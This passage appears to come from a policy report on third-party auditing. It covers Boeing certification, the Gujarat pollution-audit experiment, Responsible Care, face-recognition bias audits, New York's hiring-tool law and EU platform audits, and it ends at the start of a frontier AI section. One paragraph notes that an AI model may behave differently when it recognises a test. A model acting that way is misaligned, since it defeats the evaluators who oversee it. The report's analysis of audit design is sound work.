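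The act also ordered the expert panel's review. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and conducted over 250 interviews with staff at Boeing and the FAA. It found that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation by separating the unit's management from the design engineers and business divisions. But managers could still retaliate through pay and through the rankings that decide who goes first in temporary layoffs. Some managers who decided pay and promotions might also have to investigate safety reports.

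The FAA accepted Boeing's safety management system in 2020, and the panel agreed that the system's procedures matched international and US frameworks. But many employees did not understand their part in it. Boeing counted how many people had completed the training but did not measure what they had learned, which is the kind of box-ticking Power warned about.

The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing alone. In its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA accepts all of them and promises to track each one to completion.

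### The door-plug failure

On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused emergency exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. None of the 177 people on board suffered serious injuries. According to investigators' preliminary findings, the bolts that should have held the panel were missing after repairs at Boeing's factory (Fortune, 2024).

The FAA was issuing the certificates for all new MAX aircraft at the time, so self-certification cannot explain this failure. FAA inspectors reviewed each aircraft in person, but the missing bolts were behind the cabin wall. Moving the final decision from Boeing to the regulator had made it more independent, but the inspectors still could not see work done weeks earlier.

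The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, blamed lapses in Boeing's manufacturing and safety oversight combined with ineffective FAA inspections and audits, according to MPR News (2025). Boeing had no record of the work on the plug. The FAA had audited the company repeatedly but had not made it fix long-standing problems with how staff documented the removal of parts.

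After the accident, the FAA audited 737 production for six weeks. The *New York Times* reported that Boeing failed 33 of 89 checks and that its supplier Spirit AeroSystems, which made the body of the aircraft, failed seven of 13. Mechanics at Spirit had used a hotel key card to check a door seal. The number of problems found in six weeks raises the question of what earlier audits had covered.

Pressure on delegated employees had not stopped either. In September 2025, the FAA (2025) proposed $3.1 million in fines for violations between September 2023 and February 2024, including hundreds of quality system breaches at the two companies. In one case, a Boeing employee pressed a member of the delegated unit to approve a MAX in time for delivery, although the member had found that it did not meet the standards. The member's judgement shows that an employee can resist pressure, but the pressure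 came more than four years after the second crash and about three years after the new law.

### Delegation in 2026

The FAA has since gradually returned Boeing's power to certify new aircraft. It renewed Boeing's overall authorisation for three years from June 2025. From September 29 that year, Boeing and the FAA certified some new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks. The FAA had taken over certification of new 787s in 2022 because of production faults. On July 20, 2026, Boeing regained the right to certify all new aircraft of both types.

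The FAA has relaxed other limits. After the door-plug failure, it capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month, but by summer 2026 it had raised the cap to 47, according to Funk's *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (2026). In October it approved the MAX 10, the largest 737, after thousands of hours of test flights, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026).

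The main evidence for returning certification to Boeing was that its staff and FAA inspectors had reported similar production quality in their alternating weeks, but the FAA (2026) announcement gives no figures. The comparison was a sensible test of whether Boeing's staff were more lenient, although they knew the FAA was comparing their results with its own. It could not reveal faults that both groups missed, such as bolts hidden behind a cabin wall. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, says inspectors can now spend more time looking for problems earlier in production. If they do, that would address the weakness that the door-plug failure exposed.

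## Pollution: who pays the auditor, and what self-regulation achieved

Enron paid Andersen, Wirecard paid EY, and Boeing pays the employees who certify its aircraft. Critics often blame the payment when such checks fail, but nobody can compare those cases with what would have happened if someone else had paid. Four economists came close to making that comparison in Gujarat, a state in western India. Working with the state's pollution regulator, they randomly chose about half of 473 factories, changed how auditors there got their work and pay, and compared the results with the other factories.

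Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's self-regulation programme, ran for over a decade before making outside checks compulsory. Researchers could therefore compare its members with other chemical companies before and after the change.

### Gujarat's old audit system

Gujarat has about 5% of India's people but produces 19% of its manufacturing output, and it contains three of the country's five most polluted rivers. In 1996 the state's High Court, which thought government inspections had failed, ordered factories with a high potential for pollution to have an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and reported to the factory and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

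The court had tried to keep the auditors honest. Each four-person team needed suitable degrees and a new certificate every two years. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. After Enron, three former heads of the US markets regulator recommended this kind of compulsory rotation to Congress, without success. The board could also withdraw an auditor's certificate for false reports.

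These safeguards achieved little. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report that regulators, auditors and factories all considered the audits unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, and some auditors reportedly charged as little as 10,000. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

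The board hardly used the reports. Manufacturers went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that nobody acted on them. They lost in 2010, and the judges told the board to make sure the data did not "collect dust in the archives", according to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016).

### The experiment

The 473 plants were mostly textile factories in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. For the audits of 2009 and 2010, the researchers and the board made four changes at 233 of them:

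- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks, at the same places and with the same methods. They arrived unannounced, and their colleges never audited plants of this class.
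- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements at some of these plants, without warning their auditors.

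The results for dust from boiler chimneys show that auditors had often reported emissions as just under the legal limit when they were above it. The limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, and only 7% exceeded it. In the repeat measurements, 19% fell in that range and 59% exceeded the limit.

Auditors apparently made up numbers low enough to pass and high enough to avoid attention. Reported emissions piled up just below the limit, but real emissions did not. Real emissions would have piled up there too if factories had cut pollution only as far as the law required, or if the government had set the limit at a level most factories already met. Some auditors reported very clean plants as dirtier than they were, perhaps because inventing a typical figure was cheaper than measuring.

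Across all pollutants at these plants, about 56% of the repeat measurements were within the legal limits, compared with nearly 85% of the auditors' reported readings. The reform cut this gap from 29 percentage points to about five but did not end false reporting. At the reformed plants, 39% of the auditors' dust readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat measurements.

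The same audit firms reported more truthfully when the reformed system gave them a reason to, so replacing bad auditors with good ones cannot explain the improvement. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that the firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants under the reformed system.

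The factories also responded. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that pollution at the reformed plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

At plants whose waste water received no further treatment, biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water, averaged 191 milligrams per litre, more than six times the limit of 30. A fall of 0.30 standard deviations would bring it down to about 130. Many plants could therefore pollute much less and still break the law. The share of readings within the limits rose by 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

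The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, probably because they had the most to lose. The board threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in under 10% of cases when its own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when the reading was over ten times the limit. The board learned from honest audits which plants were the worst, and those plants already knew how it treated such offenders.

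The average effect also depends partly on a few very dirty plants that had kept the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers argue against capping because those plants had long records of violations and other samples from them were also far above average. Pollution fell under both estimates, but how much it fell is less certain than the improvement in the auditors' honesty.

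The economists tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own. Higher pay alone probably doesn't explain the results, since audit firms that worked under both systems had the extra money whichever system they were working under.

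A rough calculation put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, though the estimate of what plants spent on cutting pollution is incomplete and the value of cleaner air and water is uncertain. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people taking the repeat measurements might have started to collude with the auditors.

### When honesty pays

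A simple calculation shows why the parts of the reform needed one another. Let F be the fees an auditor would lose by reporting honestly, because this client and others would hire someone more lenient. Let L be the auditor's loss if someone exposes a false report, and p the chance of exposure. An auditor who cares only about money will be honest when

p × L > F

If F is 10 and L is 100, p must be above 10%. If a re-check always exposes a false report, the regulator must re-check more than one audit in ten. Under Gujarat's old system, auditors faced so little checking that p was close to zero, and even the threat of losing a certificate did little to deter false reports.

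Random assignment reduces F towards zero, because a factory can no longer dismiss its auditor or choose a lenient one. The factory can still offer a bribe, but re-checks increase the amount the auditor would demand. If the auditor would lose 100 (L) when exposed, and the chance of exposure is 20%, the bribe would have to be at least 20.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that travel, sampling and laboratory tests cost about 26,000 rupees per audit. An auditor on a flat fee could save that amount by inventing the results, even with no client to please. If invented results had a 20% chance of being exposed, taking real measurements would make financial sense only if exposure cost the auditor more than 130,000 rupees, nearly three audit fees. The bonuses alone were too small to make up that sum, since the best-paid auditors earned only 17,500 rupees more per audit than the worst-paid. Auditors probably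 also feared losing their certificates or their place in the scheme.

Repetition makes it easier to catch habitual cheats. A team could audit up to 15 plants a year. If it invented the results for all 15, and each plant had a 20% chance of being re-checked, the chance of at least one re-check would be about 96% (1 − 0.8¹⁵).

### Other evidence on client-paid auditors

Credit ratings raise the same problem, because the company that issues a bond often pays the agency that rates it. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by investors and the other by issuers. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

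Griffin and Tang, also in 2011, compared two teams within a single rating agency. The internal surveillance team judged collateralised debt obligations, which are securities built from bundles of loans, more accurately than the more business-oriented team that issued the ratings. The gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. An internal check can therefore be more accurate than an outward-facing one if its staff are less involved in earning the client's fees.

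Reputation may give auditors an opposing incentive to report accurately. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that more accurate auditors could charge higher prices even in Gujarat, and they expect reputation to matter more where a few large firms dominate. But they also note that recent American history gives little reason to rely on reputation without a regulator.

In every market the four economists knew of as of 2013, the audited party hired its auditor directly. Gujarat has since moved away from that model. J-PAL, a research network to which the economists belong, reports in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that the board made random assignment compulsory in 2015. 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, adds in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* that auditors now receive a predetermined fee.

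India's national Environment Audit Rules of August 2025 also assign auditors at random, according to TaxTMI, a legal information site. But Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the system still needs pooled fees and repeat audits by regulators. Without them, auditors would have less reason to be honest than they had in the experiment.

### Responsible Care without outside checks

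In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The disaster damaged the reputation of the whole American chemical industry, and the share of Americans with a favourable view of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with a self-regulation programme called Responsible Care and required its members to take part.

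The programme had ten principles and six codes, with over 100 management practices on matters such as pollution, emergencies and worker safety. The codes required certain activities but set no pollution targets, according to King and Lenox in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. A company could, for example, meet the requirement for continuing waste reduction by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never done so for breaking the codes.

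Supporters hoped that companies would learn from one another and that weak ones would be shamed, as INPO's grades shamed the heads of badly run nuclear plants. To test this, King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register in which factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. They followed 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same part of the industry.

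Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than similar companies that did not, and they then improved more slowly, by about 0.045 standard deviations a year. After 1990, only non-members sped up their reductions. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully report progress while falling behind non-members.

King and Lenox suggest that membership may have worked as a "smoke screen" by making good and bad companies look alike, which would have taken pressure off the bad ones. Their results make it unlikely that the programme greatly reduced emissions, but their evidence that it increased them is weak. When they compared each company only with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant.

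Gamper-Rabindran and Finger criticise that analysis in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*. Companies chose whether to join, and those that found it hardest to reduce pollution may have joined for help. In that case, members would have done worse than non-members even if the programme worked. The production data were also poor. A plant whose output fell by 20% might report the new level as 0.8, 8 or 80.

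Their own method relies on the rule that when a company joins Responsible Care, all its plants join. Suppose Dow Chemical joins because of strong local pressure over a plant in New Jersey. A Dow plant in Louisiana then joins too, for reasons unrelated to its own pollution. The researchers can use such cases to separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining, provided that companies don't transfer cleaner methods between plants.

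An early draft of the study found no reduction in pollution on average, and some versions of the analysis showed members' toxicity-weighted air pollution per worker rising 7% to 9% relative to other plants. The version published in 2013 covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Plants overall were reducing theirs by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to roughly four years of progress. The size of the increase depends on the data and the method, but neither version found the promised reduction.

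The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a much more favourable conclusion about accidents in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* The paper counts work-related accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Their published estimate, from 2,963 plants, is that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants per year, a 69% reduction. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even that smaller effect would save about $180 million a year.

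Membership may have reduced accidents without reducing pollution because companies bear more of the harm from accidents. An explosion can destroy a company's own plant and injure its workers, so the company has reason to follow advice on preventing one even if nobody checks. Much of the harm from routine emissions falls instead on people who live near the plant.

### Certification from 2005

King and Lenox had suggested that informed outsiders might need to check companies and punish those that did not comply. The industry partly adopted this approach. When The Duke Chronicle, a student newspaper, covered the research in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied that it had already replaced the old codes with a modern management system and introduced a compulsory security programme with third-party verification.

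*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) describes the new arrangements. From 2005, accredited audit firms had to examine each member's headquarters and facilities. All members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007 and renew their certificates every three years. The industry modelled the certification on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management.

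The auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting environmental goals and tracking progress towards them. The standard did not limit how much the company could emit, so it could pass whether its goals were ambitious or modest.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with other chemical plants before and after certification. It found no statistically detectable effect on emissions across 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also measured what certification added to the earlier programme, so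 its result is compatible with Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's finding that membership itself had prevented accidents.

Research on ISO 14001 is more divided. Vidovic and her co-authors cite studies by Potoski and Prakash (2005) and Toffel (2006) that found certified facilities reduced their pollution more than others. A 2005 study by King and colleagues found that certification reflected efforts to improve a company's management system but was not associated with lower emissions. Certifying management systems may therefore reduce pollution in some industries, but it did not measurably do so in the industry that had promised it most publicly.

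### What outside checks added

In Gujarat, about thirteen years of annual audits with a standard report format had not produced honest reporting by the time the experiment began. Auditors there measured pollution itself but had little reason to report it truthfully. Responsible Care's auditors may have been honest, but they certified management systems, and a plant can meet a management-system standard while it keeps polluting.

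Gujarat's reform dealt with both problems. Auditors measured pollution directly, someone else checked their figures, and the results went to a regulator that could cut off a factory's electricity. A company that failed a Responsible Care audit could at most lose its certificate. The comparison is imperfect, because small Indian textile factories may have had cheaper ways to cut pollution than large American chemical companies. It still suggests that adding an outside auditor achieves little unless the auditor examines the harm directly, the auditor has a reason to report it accurately, and someone acts on the report.

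Researchers could discover Responsible Care's weak results only because the law made both members and non-members report their emissions. King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. To test an AI audit scheme in the same way, researchers would need comparable records of harm from developers inside and outside the scheme.

### Measuring a pollutant and testing a model

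The reform in Gujarat worked partly because a second measurement was cheap and easy to compare with the first. An engineer could return to the same pipe within days and take another sample. Re-measuring how an AI model tends to behave across many situations is much harder. Results vary with the choice of prompts, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so a disagreement between two teams would be poor evidence that the first had lied.

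This weakens the incentive to be honest. If a regulator re-checks 20% of audits, but a re-check exposes only one false report in four, a false report has a 5% chance of being exposed. In the earlier example, with 10 at stake in fees and a loss of 100 if exposed, an auditor would expect to gain by lying.

Bonuses for accuracy could do harm. If auditors earned more when their results matched a second team's, their safest choice would be to use the same well-known tests as everyone else, and both teams would then be likely to miss the same dangers.

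Some parts of an AI audit resemble a pollution reading. A second auditor can rerun a benchmark on a stored copy of the model, or check whether the company tested the version it released. Random re-checks and accuracy bonuses would work better for these tasks than for finding unknown dangers.

Assigning auditors at random would also be harder in AI than in Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms in the first year and hundreds of similar factories. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and an auditor needs time to understand each one's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where learning about a client is expensive. A public body could also choose the auditor and collect the fee from the developer, so that the developer could not dismiss an auditor for an unwelcome report.

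## Face recognition, hiring tools and online platforms: the first AI audits

The first people to audit AI systems had to decide for themselves what to measure and what counted as a bad result, whereas Gujarat's auditors knew which pollutants to measure and what the legal limits were. In 2018, two researchers published a test of face-analysis software that they had run on their own initiative. New York City began requiring yearly audits of hiring software in 2023, and the European Union did the same for the largest online platforms, where AI systems choose much of what people see. The first EU audits came out in late 2024.

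### Gender Shades and the re-audit

Several companies sold software that guessed from a photograph whether someone was a man or a woman. The usual test photographs included too many lighter-skinned men, so a product could score well overall and still do badly on other people. For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) built a more balanced benchmark from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. They used it to test products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, and calculated the error rate for each combination of sex and skin tone. No product got more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men wrong, but the worst error rate for darker-skinned women was 34.7%.

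The researchers sent the companies their results before publishing. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs through the latest versions of the three companies' software in August 2018. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out.

| Company | Errors on darker-skinned women, first audit | Errors on darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Errors on all faces, August 2018 |
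|---|---|---|---|
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

All three companies in the first audit released new versions within seven months of it. Their overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, and error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, the group highlighted in the first audit.

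This is the clearest early sign that a repeated public audit can change what AI companies do. The photographs and the scoring stayed the same, so an easier test cannot explain the improvement. The rapid progress in face analysis at the time would not by itself explain why Amazon, with ample money and engineers, still did nearly as badly as IBM had in the first audit. The auditors did not need the companies' permission or inside access, because they could use the products as customers and already knew the right answers.

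However, nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in the first round, so they may have been improving too. The researchers also chose which companies to name, and Microsoft might have fixed its product sooner than Amazon anyway. Two rounds cannot show whether the companies kept improving once the publicity faded.

The companies may also have tuned their products to this kind of test, since by the second round they knew what sort of photographs to expect. Official portraits of politicians are also easier to read than blurred pictures from a security camera. IBM had tested its own new version on a similar set of photographs and reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini found a rate of 17%, or 46 of 271 women. The two tests differed, so IBM may have reported its result honestly, but its customers would have expected far fewer mistakes than Raji and Buolamwini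 found.

Guessing someone's sex is also a different task from matching a face to a name. Police forces use software for that matching, and it has contributed to wrongful arrests. IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition in 2020, and Amazon barred police from using its product the same year. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw the feature that guesses a person's sex. Protests over policing had also put pressure on the companies by then, so the audits were at most one cause. In *Actionable Auditing Revisited*, Raji and Buolamwini (2023) still found it difficult to turn audits into corporate accountability.

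### New York's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses such a tool must get an independent bias audit every year, post the results and tell candidates about the tool, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The employer or the software's seller normally chooses and pays the auditor.

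The law's main measure is the impact ratio. The auditor works out what share of each group the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the most successful group. Suppose a tool screens 400 men and 400 women and selects 120 of the men (30%) and 80 of the women (20%). The impact ratio for women is

20% / 30% = 0.67

Federal guidelines from 1978 treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool.

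The ratio can also be misleading when it combines different jobs. Suppose the tool screened applicants for two jobs. For the first, it selected half of the 200 men and half of the 100 women. For the second, it selected 10% of the 200 men and 10% of the 300 women. It selected men and women at the same rate for each job, but the combined ratio is 0.67 because a larger share of the women applied for the job that was harder to get. Combining jobs can also hide a bias that affects only one of them.

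Auditors therefore need to choose their data carefully. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules allow an audit to leave out certain periods of past data if it discloses this. The rules also let auditors decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### How employers could opt out

The biggest gap is in which tools the law covers. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a human's. An employer can decide, without having to tell anyone, that its recruiters give the software's score no more weight than an interview and that it therefore needs no audit.

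In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for audits from 391 employers. The students found 18 audits and 13 of the required notices to applicants. The researchers could not conclude that the other employers were breaking the law, because those employers might not use such software or might have decided that the law did not apply to them. The researchers named this situation "null compliance".

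Nearly all the published audits had impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results may also have decided that the law did not cover their tools and kept the results private. The published audits are therefore weak evidence about hiring software in general.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was responsible for enforcing the law. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined its work from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had found one breach among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible breaches that it had missed, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled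 complaints.

Applicants were poorly placed to help. According to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), they often do not know when software has screened them, and the department struggled to spot violations when employers disclosed nothing. The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the city has promised improvements. But better inspections will achieve little where an employer can argue that its tool falls outside the law.

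### Yearly audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must assess every year how its service contributes to "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content. It must also have an independent compliance team whose head reports directly to top management. Article 37 also requires a yearly audit by an outside firm, which the company chooses and pays.

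Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025) describe the law as requiring both internal and external audits. This comes close to a dual auditing ecosystem, but the compliance team is more like the second line in the Three Lines Model than an internal audit team.

The auditor rates compliance with each legal obligation as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and recommends changes unless its overall opinion is positive. The platform must then publish a response and justify rejecting any of the recommendations.

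Three of the Big Four accounting firms (EY, Deloitte and KPMG) did 17 of the first 19 audits. They had few official definitions to work with. For example, the law requires platforms to suspend people who "frequently" post plainly illegal content, but doesn't define "frequently". In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel (2025) found that EY's audit of Facebook copied the law's wording as its criteria and added Facebook's own definitions where there were any. Facebook's lowest threshold was seven violations in a year, which led to a 24-hour block. EY had agreed in its contract with Facebook's owner, Meta, not to give legal interpretations, so in effect it checked whether Facebook followed its own reading of the law.

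Definitions also varied between platforms. Users must have a "directly and easily accessible" way to change how a platform recommends content to them. Chapman (2025), in *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, found that Pinterest took the phrase to mean an option within one click, while Snapchat took it to mean tools available to all users. The definition was blacked out in the public version of TikTok's audit.

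The tests varied as well. YouTube's auditor compared recommendations before and after a user changed the settings, while Facebook's auditor seems to have relied mostly on documents and a sample of changes. EY audited all of these platforms except TikTok, so in theory it could have carried good methods from one client to the next. In the first round, it does not seem to have done so, even with a test it had already used.

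Auditors also avoided judging the algorithms. EY's report on YouTube gave no assurance about the "design, operation, and monitoring" of its algorithmic systems, and KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their audits. For systemic risk assessments, auditors mostly checked whether the platform had followed and documented a process. Holznagel argues that this falls short of the law, which requires auditors to assess compliance itself.

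### What changed in the second round

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
| Obligations with a positive opinion | 72% | 79% |
| Obligations with a positive opinion and comments | 17% | 15% |
| Obligations with a negative opinion | 11% | 6% |

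The overall opinions provide little information, because a service that fails one obligation usually gets a negative opinion. Counts for the first round also differ, with KPMG's percentage implying 16 services with negative opinions, while Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18.

The results for individual obligations look more encouraging, but they are not a reliable measure of progress. KPMG audits platforms under the DSA, and four of the services in the second round were new. The three percentages for obligations also add up to 100%, so they exclude cases in which auditors gave no conclusion. Suppose a platform passes seven obligations and fails three. If its next auditor gives no conclusion on two of those three, the failure rate drops from 30% to 12.5% (one in eight), even though the platform has changed nothing.

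The evidence of repairs is better for some specific duties. Platforms must keep a public, searchable record of the advertisements they show, and negative audit opinions on this duty fell from roughly 63% to 19%. No opinions on the rules about recommendations were negative, down from as many as 25% on some parts of those rules the year before. These rules require platforms to explain their main criteria and, on the largest services, to offer recommendations that do not rely on profiling the user, so a platform can pass while its recommendations still do harm.

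Audit results for other duties got worse. Platforms must promptly tell people who report illegal content what they decided and how to appeal. Negative opinions on this duty rose from 15% to 43%, possibly because auditors tested it harder the second time. KPMG also found little evidence that platforms' fixes to content moderation would last.

The reports became easier to compare because most auditors now listed their opinion on each obligation in a table. But the auditors were still inconsistent about how they tested each obligation, and they had no common way to test the protection of children in either round.

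### The auditor that X replaced

Auditors did agree on one practice. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) describes guidance from an industry group whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. The European Commission enforces the DSA on the largest platforms. If it is already investigating a platform over an obligation, the guidance advises auditors in many cases to give no conclusion on that obligation. Auditors explain that the Commission may have evidence they have not seen. Albert suspects that they also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. In the first round, AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok all received no conclusion on key systemic-risk duties.

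FTI Consulting, which audited X, ignored the guidance. FTI found that X had not properly examined how its recommendations, advertising and content moderation affected systemic risks. X also claimed to have assessed the risks from its use of data separately, but did not produce that assessment. X rejected FTI's recommendations, partly because the Commission was still investigating, and hired BDO for the next audit. BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

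X's switch removed the most critical auditor of the first round. The DSA allows platforms to change auditors, and X may have had other reasons for doing so, but its incentive resembled that of factories in Gujarat before the reform, which could hire a more lenient auditor. FTI still audits Pornhub and has rated it non-compliant on protecting children two years running. Pornhub still refuses to introduce site-wide age checks, which it says would push people towards less safe sites.

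### Where the Commission found more

By December 2026, companies had published many of their third-round reports. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that most companies now compare their child-protection measures with guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025. The platforms had therefore begun to use common criteria, but these came from the regulator. Similarly, Khan and colleagues found that audit reports in British medicine improved after a central body issued guidance.

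Outside groups have been more critical of the risk assessments. *From First to Second Iteration*, by the civil-society groups Liberties and EPD, found no substantive change between the first two rounds in how platforms assessed risks to elections and public debate. Stripchat, a pornography site, was the only service with a fully positive audit in 2025. MLex's *Porn platforms’ risk assessments under EU digital law fall short, report says* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a coalition including digital-rights activists and sex workers found that Stripchat's risk assessment did not fully meet any of the coalition's nine criteria. The coalition's criteria were its own, so the two results do not contradict each other, but they show that a clean audit can mean little to people with different expectations.

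The Commission has gone further than most auditors. It fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules and has since fined AliExpress €550 million over illegal and unsafe products. In November 2026, it reached the preliminary view that TikTok had not properly assessed how its feed could keep showing people videos about sadness, isolation or body image (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*).

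On December 3, 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta had identified this risk, but it remained largely unchanged over the company's first four yearly assessments. EY gave no conclusion on Facebook's risk assessment in the first round, because the Commission was investigating, and gave no overall opinion in the second. Meta can still contest the findings. If they stand, several rounds of internal assessment and outside auditing will not have fixed a problem that the company knew about.

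### Audits before standards

New York and the EU required audits before they had settled important parts of the standards for those audits. Employers were left to decide whether New York's law covered their hiring tools, and platforms to decide what the terms in the EU's law meant. Auditors had little official guidance to cite against a client's definition, and a client could replace an auditor that objected.

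Waiting for a complete standard would also have had drawbacks. The first DSA audits revealed how Facebook interpreted "frequently", which gave regulators and critics something specific to challenge. Holznagel even considers some disagreement between auditors useful, because a new law's meaning can become clearer as several parties try to interpret it. Chapman would prefer common definitions for key terms and minimum requirements for evidence. Holznagel's approach could work in the early rounds if auditors published their own interpretations, but most adopted the client's or offered none. Holznagel warns that these first audits could become the standard for later ones.

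A written standard does not guarantee useful audits either. Some American crime laboratories use software to interpret DNA samples that contain material from several people, and they audit it under a published standard. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) found that their reports often described the test samples only as "varying" in features such as the amount of DNA, so an outside expert could not tell whether the laboratory had tested the software on samples like the one in a particular case.

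The gaps in the DSA's standards now matter to a frontier developer as well. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), so OpenAI will have to assess ChatGPT's systemic risks every year and hire an outside firm to audit its compliance.

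## Frontier AI: what outside evaluators found and whether companies acted

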